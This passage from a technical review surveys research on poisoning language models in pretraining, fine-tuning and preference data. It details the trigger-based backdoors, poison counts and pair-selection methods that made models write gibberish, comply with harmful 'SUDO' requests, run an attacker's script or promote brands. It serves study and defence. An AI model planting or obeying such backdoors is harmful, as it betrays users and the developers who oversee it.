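Zhang, Rando and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after the later training, so the three of four attacks that persisted had effects of very different strength. Belief manipulation is the closest of the four to the Hotel Quillmere example. To test it, the researchers checked which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, such as one praising HP printers and one praising Epson. A model can favor the attacker's answer in this test without ever generating the advertisement unprompted in its own words. The test questions also reworded comparisons that the model had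 trained on.

The jailbreak failed because the models had never learned it properly, not because safety training removed it. Even before that training, they could not answer harmful requests coherently when the trigger was present, and often produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers suggest that learning the jailbreak requires more poison or a more capable starting model.

The study lowered the poisoning rate only for denial of service, its strongest attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and its effect was still clear at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% always meant about a million poisoned tokens. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned tokens.

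### A fixed number of documents in growing datasets

Souly and colleagues designed their pretraining experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. Larger models therefore trained on proportionally more clean data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. This gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

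Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three training runs for each of the 24 configurations produced 72 models. The poison trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger, as in the earlier denial-of-service attack. Each model then continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

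The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of that for the largest. The models also acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500 documents.

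These results rule out the rate hypothesis for this attack. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so under that hypothesis the number of poisoned documents needed should have grown 43-fold. It stayed between 100 and 250, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5, which puts a below about 0.24 in the formula above.

This limit applies when the model and its dataset grow together. Souly and colleagues note that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the dilution from the extra clean data. Within a single model size, they varied the clean data only fourfold. The rate hypothesis still fails over that range. With half the usual data, the attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, so it should have needed more than 400 with double the usual data, but 250 were enough. These thresholds alone would still allow the exponent a to be as high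 as 0.66, in which case ten times the clean data would require four or five times as many poisoned documents. The similar learning curves suggest a much smaller effect.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers always started from the same half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, regardless of the poison rate.

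In one exception, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when a single batch, the group of examples behind one update of the weights, contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In a related test, it needed about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, which is over 4,000 examples at 1,024 a batch. Documents that an attacker plants on the web would be scattered through training, so this inefficiency would rarely arise.

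The same test started from three points in Pythia's pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. The attack became effective about equally fast each time, so earlier training on clean text seems to do little to protect a model.

### What "near-constant" leaves open

Souly and colleagues tested two behaviours in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching language, both of which are simple to learn and easy to measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the figure of 250 poisoned documents, and the finding that it stays nearly constant as models grow, won't necessarily hold for a complex behaviour, such as stealing a user's data, or for much larger frontier models.

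They also measured the 72 models at the end of pretraining, before any chatbot training. In the Pythia experiments, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They then imitated safety training with up to 2,000 German questions answered in English, which reduced the German backdoor's success rate almost to zero. This test favoured the defence, because the new examples opposed the behaviour that the poison had taught. A company that did not know its model had been poisoned to recommend the Hotel Quillmere would have no reason to write examples against recommending it.

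Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They aimed to backdoor an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, so that it would download and run an attacker's script when a trigger was present. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them further on clean data with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

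The table shows results at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all later training. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was an ordinary word that could appear in folder names on a targeted machine. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, per attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, per attempt |
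|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command. Later training hardly weakened the attack, and fine-tuning strengthened it, because the models learned the chat format used in the tests only at that stage. This is good evidence that a backdoor from pretraining can survive ordinary later training, at least when that training is unrelated to the backdoor.

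The results from Hu and colleagues are weaker evidence about small amounts of poison. With the rare trigger on the largest model, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at a rate of 0.01%, and 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%. They had only one training run at each rate, which probably explains why the lowest rate did slightly better than the middle one. The 1.4% counts prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, so an attacker with a single attempt would nearly always fail.

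The lowest rate, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that broke the models of Souly and colleagues. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, similar to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents. Yet the attack with 250 documents worked every time, while the one with 2,500 hardly ever did. The harder behaviour and the later training could each help explain the difference. Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results do not show whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour would stay constant as that amount changed.

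*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling laws for poison as a share of tokens. It uses the same two kinds of poison, gibberish and switches of language, but its laws describe how well the models predict clean text, so they do not necessarily support the rate hypothesis for backdoors. Damage to general performance could depend on the rate even if a backdoor depends on the count, because poison without a trigger and clean text push the same predictions in different directions.

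### Diluting the poison in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Their poisoned examples taught it to comply if the request ended with three Latin-sounding words. For every poisoned example, they added one in which a harmful request without those words was refused. They mixed both kinds of example into fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the rest of which were harmless.

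The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the dataset's size. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had failed to teach similar behaviour in pretraining with 100 million tokens of poison, whereas the Llama model could already answer questions and only had to learn when to stop refusing.

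A similar experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, taught the model to answer in German after the trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The researchers searched for a simple formula that fitted these results and found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. These numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The useful part is the shape. A hundredfold increase in the data adds about five poisoned examples to the requirement, whereas the rate hypothesis would multiply it by 100.

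Training settings mattered more than the clean data did. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

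In these experiments, the added clean data were unrelated to the trigger and mostly unrelated to the behaviour. The results suggest that the 200 poisoned examples would still work if the travel company added 900,000 general instructions to its dataset. The results do not show what would happen if the company added thousands of travel questions that contained the umbrella sentence and were paired with ordinary answers. These counterexamples would train the model directly against the backdoor.

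*SilentCall* (2026) tests the count hypothesis on a harder behaviour, in which an agent secretly makes an extra call to a tool. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, each with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with poison rate.

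This supports the count hypothesis over a fourfold range of clean data, but the threshold is more than ten times the one for answering in German. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may therefore be nearly constant for each behaviour but differ greatly between behaviours. The stricter criterion for success and the different model could account for part of the gap. Clean data also kept the backdoor tied to its trigger in these runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave even without the trigger.

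### One hundred examples in instruction tuning

The figure of 100 poisoned examples had already appeared in 2023, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Google T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In their first experiment, they used ten datasets on sentiment and offensive language, with about 500 examples each, and added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five of them. These examples trained the models to associate "James Bond" with positive text. To test the attack, Wan and colleagues inserted the name into negative texts from 13 classification tasks that the models had not trained on.

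With 100 falsely labelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model called 92.8% of these negative texts positive. With correctly labelled examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. One hundred examples were about 2% of this training set, 20 times the highest share of poisoned data in the experiments that pretrained models from scratch. The models also trained on each poisoned example ten times. After two passes through the data, the success rate was 21.4%, and ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower. Lowering the learning rate tenfold instead reduced the success rate to 29.9%.

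In the second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task when the name appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied only how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. They then measured how far scores on new tasks fell when they inserted the name, which lowered even a clean model's scores by 8.1 points.

| Tasks containing poison | Fall in score |
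|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the training run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points |

The same number of poisoned examples thus had effects ranging from almost none to severe. The count hypothesis concerns what happens when clean data grow and the poison stays the same, so it does not imply that all sets of 756 poisoned examples are equally effective.

### A regression over 24 models

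In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues thought three model sizes were too few to settle whether larger models are more vulnerable. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned. The researchers trained each model for five passes through the data, using a memory-saving form of LoRA.

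The researchers used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and examples that taught a backdoor like the one in the sleeper-agents study, with 2025 as the year that triggers vulnerable code. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning. They then estimated how this increase depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model series and poison rates.

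| Poison | Coefficient after five passes | Standard error | p-value | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The last column multiplies each coefficient by 2.3, assuming the logarithm is natural. The effect is moderate for harmful answers, and for the code backdoor it could be due to chance. Of the three attacks, only the code backdoor has a trigger, so the study's evidence is strongest for attacks without triggers, whereas Souly and colleagues tested attacks with them.

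Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at about 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for hostility to Biden, but only 64% for the code backdoor. When they excluded Gemma-2, the tendency of larger models to learn more from the code backdoor data became statistically significant after most passes through the data. This is weak support because they excluded the series after seeing that it was the exception. They could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

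Some of the trend for harmful answers may reflect larger models' ability to write better answers rather than greater susceptibility to poisoning. The score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model refuses. If a small and a large model both stopped refusing entirely, the large one would probably score higher. Subtracting each model's pre-fine-tuning score would not correct for this, because a model that refuses scores close to zero whatever its size.

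### Are larger models easier to poison?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues described the effect of model size as an open question, and the later results have not settled it.

| Study | Model sizes | Clean data for larger models | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, positive sentiment | 770 million – 11 billion | The same | More vulnerable up to 3 billion, then level |
| Wan and colleagues, failure at any task | 770 million – 11 billion | The same | The 11-billion model was more resistant |
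| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | 604 million – 7 billion | The same | More vulnerable to context extraction; no clear pattern otherwise |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 billion – 72 billion | The same | More vulnerable, except in Gemma-2 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million – 13 billion | More, in proportion to size | About equally vulnerable |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 billion – 4 billion | The same | More vulnerable |

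"Easier to poison" has two meanings here. Most of the studies trained models of different sizes on identical data and compared how much each learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents still works when a larger model is trained on more data, as is usual. They found that it works about equally well, which is compatible with larger models learning faster from the same poison. Their finding also means that a larger model can be easier to attack in practice even if it is no more susceptible, because a developer who collects more web pages gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

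The larger models of Souly and colleagues were only as vulnerable as the smaller ones, though they might have been expected to be more so if larger models do learn faster and clean data hardly dilute the poison. The choice of behaviour may explain this, because once a smaller model responds to a trigger with random tokens, a larger one has little room to do better. Wan and colleagues explain the levelling-off in their first experiment in the same way, since their 3-billion-parameter model was already close to 100%.

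Small models may be unable to perform difficult behaviours at all. The smallest model tested by Zhang, Rando and colleagues was poor at repeating its prompt, and none of their models could answer harmful requests coherently. In experiments like these, attack success can rise with model size because larger models are more capable. That is still bad news for developers, but the rise may not continue once every model can perform the behaviour.

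In the second attack by Wan and colleagues, scores fell by 25.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter model and by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model when the trigger name appeared. Ability cannot explain why the larger model was more resistant. The attack spoiled the models' answers instead of teaching them a new skill, and a larger model may better retain what it already does well. The two experiments used the same family of models and similar poisoning methods, so much of the difference between their results is probably due to the behaviour each attack tried to produce.

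Training settings can also create or hide a trend with model size. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. The largest model was therefore undertrained by comparison, and they name incomplete training as a possible reason they saw no pattern. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for models that differed in size by a factor of nearly 50, although the best rate may vary with size. This could strengthen or weaken the apparent effect of size, because the learning rate strongly affected the number of poisoned examples needed in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

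Results also vary by chance between training runs, and few researchers can afford to train many large models. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Every run of the 4-billion-parameter model reached at least 87.9%, so the largest model was clearly the most vulnerable. But one run of the smallest model reached 30.6%, so a single run at each size could have wrongly shown it to be more vulnerable than the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

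The way an attacker writes the poison can matter more than all of this. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document using the same 4-billion-parameter model, the same ordinary trigger and the same poisoning rate of 0.1%. After the later training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one style and 3.2% with the other.

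## Poisoned human feedback

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can write the exact answer they want the model to give. Preference data offer less control, because a preference pair records only which of two responses someone liked better, and the model later writes its own responses.

### What an attacker can change in a pair

Write a preference pair as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Poisoning it is the operation

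P(x, y_w, y_l) = (T(x), L(y_w, y_l)).

T can add a trigger to the prompt. L can rewrite either response or swap the preferred and rejected responses, so that L(y_w, y_l) = (y_l, y_w). The poison set contains pairs in training but only prompts at test time, when there is no ranking to alter. Researchers look for the poison behaviour in the trained model's output, which may resemble neither response in any pair. If the company runs the training, the deployment is data poisoning. The attacker's role determines how much of a pair they control.

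| Attacker | Prompt | Responses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only ranks | No control | No control | Chooses it |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Writes it | The model writes them | Chooses it |
| Contributor of whole pairs to a public dataset | Writes it | Writes them | Chooses it |
| User who votes on answers | Writes it | The model writes them | Votes for or against one answer |

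An annotator who only ranks responses could make the travel assistant favour expensive hotels or long answers, since some responses already have those features. They could not promote the invented Hotel Quillmere, because no model would mention it unprompted. Promoting it requires someone who can insert responses that mention the hotel or get the model to write them.

### Through a reward model and reinforcement learning

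Suppose a contributor adds a pair whose prompt asks about Lisbon and ends with the umbrella sentence. The preferred response recommends the Quillmere, and the rejected one recommends the guesthouse near the river. In RLHF, the pair first helps to train the reward model r, which gives each response a score. The usual assumption is that people prefer y_w with probability

σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

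and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. The poisoned pair therefore pushes the Quillmere's score above the guesthouse's when the umbrella sentence is present.

The language model π then writes responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalises moving away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The training algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

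The poison can lose its effect at several points. The reward model may not learn the trigger, or the developer may use new prompts for reinforcement learning that do not contain it. Even if the trigger appears, the language model has to write the name "Hotel Quillmere" before the reward model can reward it. The penalty also discourages large changes in behaviour.

### Through direct preference optimisation

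DPO removes the separate reward model by solving the same problem on paper. For a given prompt, the model that maximises the objective above is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Substituting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

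−log σ(m), where m = β(log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The preference margin m is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Swapping the two responses reverses its sign.

A poisoned pair now acts on the language model directly, without the model having to write the Quillmere answer first. But the loss rewards only a relative change. If the probability of the Quillmere answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million while that of the guesthouse answer stays the same, m is 0.69 at a common setting of β = 0.1. This corresponds to a 67% preference for the Quillmere in the loss, yet customers would almost never see the hotel mentioned. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one reason their DPO-trained models learned the poisoned preference but expressed it in only a minority of answers.

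### Where the flips fall

An idealised case shows how much depends on which pairs the attacker flips. Suppose the data contain many copies of one pair, and the attacker flips a share p of them. The average loss is

−(1 − p) log σ(m) − p log σ(−m).

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(m) = 1 − p, so the best margin is

m = ln((1 − p)/p).

With 5% of copies flipped, the margin m is ln 19, or about 2.9, in favour of the right answer. The margin falls to zero when half the copies are flipped, and the model ranks the wrong answer higher only when more than half are.

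Now suppose the company has 10,000 pairs and the attacker flips 500 of them, which is always 5% of the data.

| Location of the 500 flips | Margin with the umbrella sentence | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all prompts | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| On all 500 prompts that contain the sentence | Negative, without limit | Positive, without limit |
| On 500 of 800 prompts that contain the sentence | −0.5 | Positive, without limit |

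The effect of flipped preference pairs on how a model answers a particular kind of prompt depends on their share of the pairs from which it learns to answer such prompts. By using a trigger that honest annotators never use, an attacker can control all of those pairs with a small part of the dataset. Adding clean pairs dilutes flips that are spread over all prompts, but not flips on prompts that contain the trigger.

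The calculation assumes that honest annotators always agree and that the model can reach any margin, treats triggered and ordinary prompts separately, and trains until the loss is as low as possible. In practice, datasets rarely repeat a pair, training stops early, and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. The formula also holds for reward models, because their loss has the same form, but it doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows.

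Random flips matter even less when honest annotators already disagree. If they prefer the worse response 25% of the time, the margin without an attack is ln 3, or 1.10. Flipping 5% of the pairs at random raises the share of wrong rankings to 27.5% and lowers the margin only to 0.97.

### A backdoor that works in the reward model first

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested an attack by an annotator who writes prompts and ranks the replies. They used 42,537 conversations that Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless. In each conversation they poisoned, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They aimed to create a universal backdoor, which would make the model comply with any harmful request containing "SUDO".

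They measured how often Llama 2 reward models scored the safer response higher. The table gives results for the model with 7 billion parameters.

| Poisoned conversations | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would not notice the poisoning. Six other trigger strings worked about as well as "SUDO", and a reward model with 13 billion parameters was about equally vulnerable.

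The language model was much harder to poison. After PPO, Rando and Tramèr had the models answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in models of both sizes only when at least 5% of the data, about 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough when PPO ran through the prompts twice, or when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, though the backdoor from the murder conversations worked poorly on other subjects.

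Rando and Tramèr suggest that PPO needs enough triggered prompts for the model to learn that harmful answers to them earn a high reward. Their setup favoured the attacker in one respect, because PPO reused the prompts that had been used to train the reward model. Fresh prompts might never have included the trigger.

They also report that the poisoned models stayed harmless on prompts without the trigger. In the published samples, however, the models with 10% poison answered such prompts with only an ellipsis. That counts as harmless, so a harmlessness score alone cannot show whether a model is still useful. The clean models also answered poorly, often with just "Sorry, what?", so the poison may not be the cause.

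When Rando and Tramèr trained models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, the backdoor did not extend to new prompts. They concluded that reinforcement learning made it generalize. Souly and colleagues later planted a similar backdoor in a Llama 3.1 chat model with supervised fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning is not always necessary.

### Flipping rankings to lengthen answers

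An annotator who cannot write prompts has to work with pairs that already exist. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, by flipping rankings in a safety dataset of 330,000 pairs. Their method, RankPoison, chooses the pairs in three steps:

1. It finds pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response.
2. It keeps those that a clean reward model scores most nearly equally, so that flipping them does little damage to safety. The number it keeps equals 25% of the dataset.
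3. It flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, until 5% of the dataset is poisoned.

The researchers then trained a reward model and used PPO to train a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares RankPoison with flipping random pairs from the first step.

| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
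| Average length of the final model's answers | 63 tokens | 74 tokens | 86 tokens |
| Answer longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison only made the reward model roughly indifferent to length, but the final model's answers became a third longer. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, large changes in the reward model had little effect on the final model until 5% of the data was poisoned. One plausible reason for the difference is that any model writes answers of varying length, which reinforcement learning can select among, while a model that nearly always refuses harmful requests produces few compliant answers to reward.

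RankPoison can also use a trigger that is already in the data. When Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped only pairs whose question began with "How", the final model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of such questions and to 54.4% of others. Because many ordinary questions begin with "How", many clean pairs still trained the model towards the original preference. In the idealised case, this would make the effect weaker than with a secret word. *GREAT* (2025) also looks for natural kinds of prompt that can replace a fixed trigger, and clean pairs would counteract its attack in the same way.

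The attacker must see the whole dataset to choose the pairs. The main version of the attack also uses a clean reward model, although a separate safety classifier worked about as well. As a defence, the researchers removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss. This shortened the average answer to 77 tokens but raised the share of harmful answers to 12.0%.

### Inserting praise for a product

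Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, studied the attack closest to promoting the Quillmere. Their attacker adds whole pairs to a public dataset so that the model will mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative way. There is no trigger. A language model wrote replies that resembled the preferred ones but mentioned the name, and the researchers used them to build three kinds of pair:

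- A reply with the wanted sentiment beats the reply that annotators had rejected.
- A reply with the wanted sentiment beats one that mentions the name with the opposite sentiment.
- The reply that annotators had rejected beats one that mentions the name with the opposite sentiment.

They added 3,500 such pairs to a set of 349,000 from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic (4.6%). For six names and two sentiments, they trained reward models with 3 billion parameters and language models with 11 billion. They used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In this method, the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model is trained on those answers. They repeated this three times.

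On average across the names, the poisoned reward models scored the attacker's replies above the originally preferred ones 80% to 95% of the time. Clean reward models did so 14% to 31% of the time on the Anthropic data, but 62% to 67% of the time on the Reddit data. The poison therefore explains only part of the high rate on Reddit. The language model may also have written better replies than Reddit's users.

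The attack on the final model counted as successful if the wanted mentions became more frequent with each round and appeared in at least 10% of answers. It succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, name and sentiment. With positive sentiment, at least 95% of answers contained the wanted mention for all six names on the Anthropic data and four of the six on the Reddit data. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five combinations they stayed at or below 3% of answers.

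The attack can succeed at 1% without a trigger because the unusual feature is in the responses. Few clean pairs compare an answer that praises Coca-Cola with one that doesn't, so few contradict the inserted pairs on that point. The same would apply to an invented hotel. The result is therefore consistent with the idealised case, in which flips spread over all prompts need a majority.

The 1% figure also understates how much poison the final model was trained on. Baumgärtner and colleagues first fine-tuned the language model on only the preferred replies, and the attacker's replies made up 5.1% of that smaller set for Reddit. As a result, the model sometimes produced the mention the attacker wanted, and the reward model could then select it. When a clean reward model chose among a poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that contained the name until most of the answers did. The researchers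 therefore recommend using different data sources for fine-tuning and for training the reward model. However, they tested only re-ranking and did not train a new model on the clean reward model's choices.

An attack this strong can defeat its own purpose, because users would soon complain about an assistant that mentioned Coca-Cola in almost every reply, whatever the question.

### Choosing the most influential pairs

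In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the harmful backdoor attack with DPO, using the same Anthropic conversations and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They again added a trigger to the end of the poisoned prompts and reversed the rankings.

When they chose the pairs at random, DPO needed a poison rate of about 4% to 5%, much the same as PPO. They then trained a model on the clean data, calculated the margin m for every pair, and poisoned the pairs with the largest margins. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, explains why this helps. For one pair it is

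−β σ(−m)[∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

The factor σ(−m) is close to zero for a pair the model already ranks confidently. Flipping such a pair reverses the sign of m and brings the factor close to 1, so the pairs ranked most confidently have the most influence on training when they are flipped.

With this selection, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough for the attack to work, though their Llama 2 results qualify this claim. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. A second score, from a clean reward model, is higher when the trigger makes answers more harmful.

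| Poison | Passes through the data | GPT-4 rating | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 5 | 2.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2 | 2.09 | 0.78 |
| 0.5%, selected | 5 | 3.42 | 2.46 |
| 4%, random | 2 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| 4%, random | 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| 4%, selected | 5 | 4.24 | 5.55 |

Selection clearly made the poison more effective, but whether 0.5% of selected poison matches 4% of random poison depends on the score used. By GPT-4's rating, the selected poison matched the random poison only after five passes. By the reward model's score, it was more effective after two and three passes but less effective after four and five. The attacker also needs access to the model, because the influential pairs differ between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, though, so an attacker could sometimes use one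 model to choose pairs for another.

Flipping rankings without a trigger was far harder. Even with selected pairs, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of random flips at 50%. The result for random flips is roughly what the idealised case predicts, since there they cancel the preference at exactly 50%.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, give a mathematical reason why the choice of pairs matters. They consider a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of features ψ(x, y). Flipping a pair changes the factor in its gradient from −σ(−m) to σ(m), and these always differ by 1. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed vector,

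v = β[ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)],

however far training has progressed. To make the model settle on chosen weights, the attacker must find flips whose vectors add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean data at those weights. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip contributes at most 2β, so the attack takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out, which is why scattered flips achieve little.

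This bound implies that each flip has less effect when β is smaller, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models with a smaller β were more vulnerable. The two results need not conflict, because the bound treats g as fixed. In practice, g also depends on β, and a smaller β lets a model move further from its starting point for the same margin.

Yang and colleagues summarise earlier theory as showing that the number of preference pairs an attacker must insert grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. That theory, from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), relies on simplified models and leaves open whether the results extend to other models. It therefore doesn't settle whether a fixed number of pairs containing a trigger would work on a large language model.

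Filters designed for other attacks (spectral signatures, gradient clustering and removing high-loss pairs) missed most of the poison in the DPO backdoor. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had selected which pairs to poison, but little when the pairs were random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead changes DPO to discard suspicious pairs or give them less weight. Discarding helps most when the flips are concentrated on high-impact pairs, which are the pairs Pathmanathan and colleagues select.

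### Why the thresholds differ

| Attack | What the attacker does | Training | Poison rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Adds a trigger and flips the ranking | Reward model, then PPO | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the final model |
| RankPoison | Flips rankings | Reward model, then PPO | 5% in the main experiment |
| Best-of-Venom | Inserts pairs | Fine-tuning, reward model, best-of-N | 1% of pairs and 5.1% of fine-tuning data (Reddit) |
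| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | Adds a trigger and flips the ranking | DPO | 4–5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | Adds a trigger and flips the ranking | DPO | 0.5% |

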